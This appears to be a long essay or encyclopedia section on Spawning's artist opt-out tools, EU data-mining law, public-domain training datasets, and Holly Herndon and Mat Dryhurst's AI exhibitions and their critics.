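AI as Normal Technology's *Artists can now opt out of generative AI. It’s not enough* used these figures to argue that opting out pushes a developer's costs onto artists. At the time, artists had to find and mark each image separately. If this took one minute per image and an artist's time was worth $15 an hour, opting out 100 million images would cost artists $25 million in unpaid work, about a quarter of what Stability AI had raised by then. Spawning later let users select many images at once, so the estimate is now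 too high. But the article also argued that many artists did not know their work was in the data, and faster selection does not help them.

Some artists wanted the opposite rule, under which developers could use only work that someone had offered for training. Spawning added a way for artists to opt in, but the work of artists who did nothing remained available for training.

In early 2024 Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* reported that Stability AI had kept its promise and removed opted-out images from the training data of Stable Diffusion 3 and another model, Stable Cascade. Spawning had an interest in showing that its registry worked. Creative Commons also named Stability AI as a user of Spawning's lists, and said that Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, showed which images in a dataset had been opted out by their owners.

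### What the law requires

AI as Normal Technology had also objected that no law made developers respect an opt-out. Spawning replied that European law did. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets companies copy works they can lawfully access for "text and data mining", the analysis of large amounts of material by computer. Under Article 4, however, a rights holder can reserve the rights in an appropriate way, such as a machine-readable notice, and companies then need permission to copy the work for this purpose.

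This is a good answer to the claim that opt-outs were purely voluntary, and AI as Normal Technology added it to its article. It still leaves large gaps. Article 3 lets research organisations and cultural institutions mine works for research even if the owner objects. Spawning acknowledged that people disputed whether the rules covered generative AI, and how they applied when a company collected data in one country and sold its product in another. Artists also have to make the effort to opt out, because the directive presumes permission until they object.

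The law also does not specify which notices a company must look for. Spawning proposed ai.txt, modelled on robots.txt, the file in which a website's owner lists pages that search engines should not read. Software usually checks robots.txt when it first collects links, so a company working from an existing table of links, such as LAION-5B, may never check it, even if the owner has since changed her mind. According to Spawning's *ai.txt*, AI developers would check the new file each time they downloaded a picture, so a change would apply to the next model.

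Few news publishers adopted the file. IPTC's */ai.txt*, a 2026 survey by the international standards body for the news media, found it on the sites of 4 of 502 publishers. Two of the four are Danish newspapers, and the others are in Brazil and Benin. Spawning set out to help artists rather than news publishers, who may prefer other notices, but publishers have technical staff and a strong interest in controlling their work. If so few of them use the file, developers have little reason to look for it.

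By October 2024 the registry covered about 2 billion web addresses. When Hugging Face compared it with Conceptual Captions 3M, a well-known dataset of captioned images, 25.4% of the links had been opted out, a far larger share than opt-outs had reached in 2023. Opting out seems to work at scale when platforms or owners of whole websites do it, which supports the argument in "AI as Normal Technology" that individuals could not solve the problem one image at a time.

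Even a perfect registry could not remove a work from a model already trained on it, and for this reason Rasin (2025), writing as a law student, called opt-outs "an empty promise". *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* describes another problem that matters especially to musicians. If a composer opts out her own recording, software that looks for that recording will not recognise a bootleg of a concert or someone else's performance of the same piece.

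### Starting from the public domain

Spawning's next project, Source.Plus, was a platform that offered nearly 40 million images for AI training. Despite the similar name, it was separate from the Source+ standard. It avoided the need for opt-outs because its images were either in the public domain, and so free of copyright, or under a CC0 licence, with which an owner gives up all rights. Spawning's *Announcing Source.Plus* also promised collections of newer work that artists could license at their own prices.

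Spawning stored the images itself so that developers' downloads would not burden museums' servers. About 23 million came from museums, libraries, archives and similar institutions, 11 million from Wikimedia Commons and 3 million from iNaturalist, where people share photographs of plants and animals. Meyer, Padgett and colleagues (2024) described in *Public Domain 12M* how they cut the collection to 12.4 million images for a training dataset. They set aside 8.7 million scans of printed or handwritten pages, removed duplicates and very small files, and used a model trained on human ratings to discard the less attractive half.

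A second model wrote new captions, which caused an unexpected problem. The model might caption a nineteenth-century painting with the name of a living artist whose style was similar. An image generator trained on that caption could then respond to the artist's name as if it had learned from her work. The team removed such names, but the problem shows how hard it is to keep a dataset separate from the models used to prepare it.

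The dataset was meant for Public Diffusion, an image generator that artists could fine-tune, or train further, on a small set of their own pictures. In Spawning's *A Fireside Chat with the Creators of Public Diffusion*, Meyer said those pictures would then be the only copyrighted work in the model. Artists could rent out the result as a "style plug-in" and keep most of the fee. Meyer recalled art schools where most students wanted nothing to do with generative AI, while the other 20% demanded to learn it before they graduated. He hoped a model with a clear legal origin would suit both the schools and artists who had stayed away.

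Because the dataset relied on old pictures, it covered some subjects poorly. The team found only about ten corgis in it, too few for the model to learn what a corgi is. Meyer cited research suggesting that around 600 images were enough to teach a model a new concept, so artists could fill some gaps through fine-tuning. Meyer and colleagues acknowledged that the dataset also leaned towards Western art and the past.

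The project does not fully fit Herndon's views on consent. In 2019 she objected that dead composers cannot opt in, and the same objection applies to the painters in a museum's public-domain collection. One of the sample images for Public Diffusion was a portrait in the style of Van Gogh. Dryhurst's remark about Rembrandt suggests how the couple might respond, but that answer replaces consent with a judgement about whose work is old and famous enough to use.

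It is also unclear how much of this later work was Herndon's. She and Dryhurst spoke for the company at its launch and during the opt-out campaign. Meyer, Nick Padgett, Cullen Miller and Laura Exline, all of Spawning, wrote the dataset paper. Meyer and Padgett presented Public Diffusion, and Mozilla identified Miller as the company's vice president of policy. Herndon co-founded the company, but the available credits do not show that she developed these projects.

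### Spawning in 2026

Meyer said in the interview about Public Diffusion that a small group of artists had begun testing it and that Spawning aimed to release it for everyone to download the following year. In June 2026, Spawning's Hugging Face page still listed no public models. It had five datasets, the most recent updated in July 2025.

Have I Been Trained?, the search tool that made Spawning well known, gained a feature called Face Reveal in September 2025. By spring 2026 the site was down for maintenance, according to *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, a profile in an online catalogue of data-licensing projects. Reports that Source.Plus has closed and that its web address is for sale remain unconfirmed. Spawning may still be working out of public view, but artists can no longer rely on the search tool.

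## Museum exhibitions, honours and critics, 2022 to 2026

Before the pandemic, Herndon and Dryhurst presented their work mostly on records and in concert. Since then, their largest projects have been exhibitions. The format suits their view of AI, because a model can keep producing new songs for as long as someone runs it. Herndon has said that the model itself is the artwork. Hans Ulrich Obrist, artistic director of the Serpentine gallery in London, quoted this to her for Art Basel and asked how anyone could exhibit a model. She planned to show the training data too, as art that people had made. A museum also gave the couple a room where visitors could help make training data.

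### Protocol art

The couple call this approach protocol art. A protocol is a set of rules that lets separate people or machines work together, such as the rules computers use to exchange email. A protocol artist makes the rules, data and system that other people or programs use to make songs or pictures. For Holly+, for example, Herndon supplied the voice and the terms, and strangers made the music.

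In *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst on Artificial Psychedelia* (Bauman, 2025), Herndon repeated a line from the couple's book, "Don't confuse the media for the art". Dryhurst gave Le Random an economic reason for this view. A program can now generate a three-minute song in about twenty seconds, so music piles up faster than anyone can listen to it. He therefore thinks the valuable part is "upstream of the media", for example in a model or a detailed profile of someone's taste.

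It is hard to say where protocol art begins, because composers have for centuries written scores, which are also sets of rules from which other people make music. Dryhurst's answer to Bauman was that he and Herndon try to build systems people could use, whether or not anyone does. Herndon admitted that this can make it difficult to tell an art project from a company, as is the case with Spawning. *Protocol as Poetry* (2025) uses the term differently, applying it to blockchain works by the pseudonymous artist Pak, and argues that existing definitions do not clearly separate the genre from other art.

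### *xhairymutantx*

The Whitney Museum in New York commissioned *xhairymutantx* for its 2024 Biennial. The work is an image generator on the museum's website that produces a strange figure with an excessive amount of red hair for almost any prompt.

An image generator forms an embedding for a name that appears in enough training captions. The embedding is a list of numbers that roughly represents what the pictures with that name have in common. Most large image models have one for "Holly Herndon". In 2021 she, Dryhurst and Jordan Meyer, later a co-founder of Spawning, developed a technique for examining it and made a series of portraits, *Classified*, from what they found. According to the artists' account in the Whitney Museum's *xhairymutantx*, the models associated her name mainly with her hair, barely with her face, and not at all with her work.

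Herndon and Dryhurst wanted to change this. They decided to exaggerate the existing idea of Herndon, a method they called "cliche amplification". Some artists try "data poisoning", which means altering pictures so that a model trained on them learns something false. The couple doubted that this would work on a well-established name, because developers might discard pictures that contradicted what earlier models had learned. Franziska Muller and Lenna Stam made a costume with red braids that reached the floor. The couple photographed Herndon in it, fine-tuned an image model on the photographs, and refined the model until it consistently produced the same character.

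Every picture a visitor generates goes into a gallery on the museum's site with the caption "Holly Herndon". A company collecting images for its next AI model may pick them up, and the couple hoped that the Whitney's reputation would help them pass the company's filters. The site's counter has reached 60,903 images. Requests for incendiary pictures produce kittens, and the artists wrote that if AI models come to associate Herndon with kittens, it will be the fault of people who tried to misuse the work.

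The artists reported no effect on any other model. They wrote that there was "little reason" why the plan would fail, which seems too confident. Sixty thousand pictures is a lot for one name, but developers can filter out AI-generated images or near-duplicates, and some may never collect images from the site. Testing the idea would require comparing pictures of Herndon from models trained before and after 2024, and new photographs of her could still explain a difference.

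The plan also depends on companies taking pictures from websites without asking, a practice Spawning had built tools to counter. Herndon offered these pictures herself, though. She could not control what the models would do with them, and the couple accepted that, as they had with Holly+.

### *The Call*

Serpentine North, a gallery in London's Kensington Gardens, showed *The Call* from 4 October 2024 to 2 February 2025. The couple started from the idea that if companies treat all art as training data, artists might as well make the data itself a work of art.

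They first wrote a songbook of hymns and singing exercises for teaching a model to sing, much as Herndon had once read out lists of sentences for Spawn. She told Bauman that the songbook mixed the British choral repertoire with Sacred Harp. Algomus, an AI and music research group at the University of Lille, built a model to help with the writing, and the couple used it for the hymn "O'er the Wires". Evelyn Saylor, who had taught the *PROTO* ensemble to sing in the Sacred Harp style, arranged the songbook.

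In spring 2024 the couple took it to 15 choirs around the United Kingdom, from Bristol to Belfast and the Scottish town of Beith. Eight soloists wearing headset microphones stood in a circle, with the rest of the choir around them. Four more microphones recorded the whole room. An ambisonic microphone in the middle, which also captures the direction of sounds, was meant to keep the recordings useful for future technology. A fault duplicated one of its channels in every session but the first, according to Serpentine's *Dataset Card for UK Choral AI Dataset*. The finished dataset has 483 recordings. Some descriptions mention more than 15 choirs, probably because Serpentine added a session from the end of the exhibition in which visitors could sing for the dataset.

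The French music research institute IRCAM trained the choral model on the better takes, with help from researchers at Stability AI, the company that had honoured Spawning's opt-outs. The model's name, Choral Diffusion, refers to a method in which a program learns to remove noise from examples. Once trained, the program can turn pure noise into a new example, step by step.

Visitors heard the results in a gallery room arranged like a chapel and could join in the call and response. The couple and the Berlin architecture studio sub had also built *The Hearth*, an organ that makes sound with fans normally used to cool AI processors. A writer at Artnet News found the music "oddly affecting". Frankel gave the show four stars out of five in the Time Out review *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst* and recommended it to anyone who likes data-protection training.

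### Who controls the choirs' recordings

Frankel's joke referred to the legal experiment behind the show. Serpentine wanted the singers to have a say in what happened to their recordings afterwards, which is more than an opt-out gives them. It set up what it called a trusted data intermediary, a team made up of its curators, lawyers and an independent data steward, Jennifer Ding. The team would find out what the singers wanted, put their wishes into contracts and deal with AI developers on their behalf.

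*My Voice, Your Voice, Our Voice*, by Ding, Jäger and colleagues, describes how the team held online meetings and then surveyed all 15 choirs. Only 4% of respondents were uncomfortable with Herndon and Dryhurst training a model for the exhibition, but over 25% were uncomfortable with other people doing so. This is good evidence that a simple yes or no to AI training misses what people care about. Respondents also wanted credit for their choir (92%) far more often than for themselves (34%). Some found it dehumanising to hear their singing called "data".

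The team then asked singers to vote on possible licence terms. Only 37 of the hundreds who had sung voted. Nine in ten voters agreed to share the recordings with people who followed the licence, and about eight in ten supported non-commercial use with credit to the choirs. The more cautious voters opposed public sharing.

Two contracts formalised these preferences. In one, singers used their rights as performers to set conditions for later use. In the other, soloists, whose voices could identify them, let the intermediary exercise their data-protection rights.

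In January, Serpentine (2025) issued a licence that broadly follows the vote. People may use the recordings for non-commercial art, research, education or private purposes, but may not pass them on or extract a soloist's voice. Anyone who publishes a model trained on the recordings must let others use it on similar non-commercial terms. Users must also obey a code of conduct, although the licence leaves the code's web address blank.

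Herndon told Art Basel that the arrangement would let the choirs govern the use of the dataset, but that overstates their rights under the licence. Anyone who wants to use the recordings commercially needs Serpentine's permission, and the licence does not require Serpentine to consult the singers again. When a licence ends, the user has to delete the recordings, but the deletion clause does not mention models already trained on them. Spawning's registry had the same gap. Serpentine had released only a compressed preview of the dataset, so few outsiders had seriously tested the terms.

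### *Starmirror*

The couple regard *Starmirror* as the German chapter of the same project. It ran at the KW Institute for Contemporary Art in Berlin from 31 October 2025 to 18 January 2026, and at K21 in Düsseldorf from 27 June to 11 October 2026. Herndon felt that people had celebrated German classical music too much, so the couple turned to Hildegard of Bingen, a twelfth-century abbess who composed, wrote about medicine and recorded her visions. Her *Ordo Virtutum* is a morality play in which a soul chooses between good and evil.

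Hildegard's scores use neumes, early signs that show how a melody moves but leave much of the performance to the singer. The musicologist Thomas Fournil translated the scores into a form a computer could read, which required much guesswork. Valentin Crogiez and Mathieu Giraud of Algomus trained a model, Ur-Hildegard, on the result. It produces written notes rather than sound. The team also made it write several melodies at once, as if this technique had reached Hildegard.

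In 2019 Herndon dismissed systems of this kind as tied to the past. The added melodies partly address that criticism, because Hildegard did not write that way. But Hildegard cannot opt in, and neither could the dead composers Herndon was worried about in 2019.

Before the opening, a three-woman ensemble, the choir Byrdland and an invited audience recorded several songs from the model's scores at KW. On seven Sundays during the exhibition, the ensemble and a different Berlin choir each time, including Korean and Chinese groups, led visitors through an hour of call and response. Between the chants, an AI-generated voice invited people to "offer" their contributions.

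KW Institute for Contemporary Art's *Starmirror* (2025) explains that these recordings would train a Berlin AI choir, due to debut in Düsseldorf. The machine singing in the Berlin show therefore came from the model made for *The Call*. When the exhibition moved to K21, visitors again sang with local choirs on Sundays. Artdaily's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst transform K21 gallery* (2026) described the installation as a recording studio, a place to listen and a "living archive".

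*Starmirror* collected pictures as well as voices. Its first room displayed objects based on Public Diffusion, Spawning's image model, and invited visitors to download an app. The app sends people on walks to find things missing from the model's public-domain dataset. The artists' slogan for it was that humans should "stroll, not scroll".

### Lipinsky de Orlov's criticism

The singing sessions were very popular, and one apparently broke KW's attendance record. The day after the Berlin show closed, the art historian Lipinsky de Orlov published *Divine Intervention* (2026), a hostile review, in The Public Review, which she co-founded. She had admired *PROTO*, which she called "pretty spectacular". Some of her objections apply to AI art in general, but the more interesting ones are about this exhibition. Herndon and Dryhurst had addressed several of these points in interviews the previous November.

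Lipinsky de Orlov argued that the religious staging made AI more mysterious. The hall had a tall wooden ladder rising into light, singers in white robes, and the fan organ arranged like an altarpiece. The introductory text contained the idea that AI models "coordinate humans", but no simple explanation of how a model works. She first assumed the singing was AI-generated, then worked out from the booklet that people were performing six of the ten pieces. This is a serious failure for an exhibition meant to reveal the human contribution to AI.

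The couple had reasons for the staging. Herndon grew up with church singing as the centre of social life, and she thinks a choir makes it easy to understand how small contributions add up to something large. They also saw a likeness between Hildegard's ranks of angels and the layers of technical rules that shape culture today. But Dryhurst told Bauman that he wanted to prompt "psychedelia" in people, and described singing for the machine as a leap of faith. Such wonder may attract people to the subject, but it does not explain anything to them, so Lipinsky de Orlov's objection largely stands. The Sunday sessions are the best argument against it, because participants at least learned where a choral model's data comes from.

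She also pointed out that the exhibition never mentioned the energy and materials AI consumes, even though a mass of cables hung from the organ. The couple did not address this in the KW booklet or in either of the November interviews. They keep their own AI processors at home, which suggests that some of their work uses little computing power compared with a commercial model, but this can't be confirmed without figures.

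Her most serious charge was that the exhibition turned visitors into a source of data for art that the couple would own. She compared this with commercial platforms, whose users give up their data in exchange for the service. Dryhurst had told Bauman that anyone who did not want to be recorded could keep their mouth shut. Giacinti (2025) reported a better defence in *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst*. The couple asked participants what should happen to the recordings, and the participants chose to put them in the public domain.

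This means the couple cannot keep the recordings for themselves. But as Lipinsky de Orlov had noted, people can still profit from public data. The Berlin singers gave up a source of income and the control that Serpentine had tried to secure for the British choirs. In 2024 Herndon told Art Basel that groups should be able to earn from the datasets they create, but it is hard to charge for something anyone may use for free. The November interviews contain no other proposal for sharing income with the visitors.

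The couple's broader defence is that people blame AI for the faults of the platform economy, in which companies profit by holding users' attention. In *Who Shapes Culture?*, Dryhurst again made this case to Meier, arguing that the attention economy has shaped culture more profoundly than AI has. Lipinsky de Orlov replied that the *Starmirror* app is a platform too. The app sends people outdoors and adds what they find to a public archive, which is clearly better than an app designed to keep them scrolling. But someone still has to run it and decide what goes into the archive, and the booklet does not explain how visitors could influence those decisions.

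This disagreement stems from Herndon's view that creativity is collective. She calls the voice a "communal organ" because people learn to speak and sing by imitating others, then use what they learn in their own way. She told Bauman that large works have always needed many people, even when one artist got the credit. Dryhurst added that album covers had little room for names, whereas a model could preserve a full record of who did what. He does not feel that sharing credit makes him less of an author.

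Herndon and Dryhurst credit their collaborators at length, and KW's booklet lists everyone from the lighting designer to the legal adviser, but the visitors who sang are anonymous. If creativity is as collective as Herndon believes, deciding what these people should get in return is even more important. Yet the couple told Giacinti that they were less interested in questions of authorship and intellectual property than in contributing to culture.

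### Venice and the honours

In 2026 the couple also curated *Strange Rules*, an exhibition of protocol art at Palazzo Diedo in Venice, with Obrist and Adriana Rispoli. It coincided with the Biennale. COEVAL's *'Strange Rules' Mat Dryhurst and Holly Herndon at Palazzo Diedo Venice* describes their own contribution, *Attention Guild*, as a parliament on two levels. People speak on the ground floor, and AI agents hold a parallel debate above them.

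Herndon and Mat Dryhurst have appeared in the Power 100, ArtReview magazine's annual ranking of influential people in art, since 2021, according to the biography in Serpentine's *Holly Herndon & Mat Dryhurst* (2024). The biography also lists both among TIME's most influential voices in AI in 2024. This seems to be a mistake, since Mutambu's *Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst’s Call and Response* (2024) dates the list to 2023 and mentions only Herndon. According to Serpentine, Austria's foreign minister presented the couple with the first Digital Human Rights Award in 2024 for their work on data. Herndon alone held a Berlin Artistic Research Programme fellowship in 2024/25, which supported research for *The Call*.

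The German Federal Cultural Foundation chose *Starmirror* as one of eleven projects for its Art & AI programme, with grants of 100,000 to 240,000 euros each. The foundation had also helped pay for Spawn. Lipinsky de Orlov objected that governments were finding money for AI art while cutting other cultural budgets. This is a reasonable complaint about cultural policy, but without such grants more artists would probably depend on companies, a problem Dryhurst had complained about.
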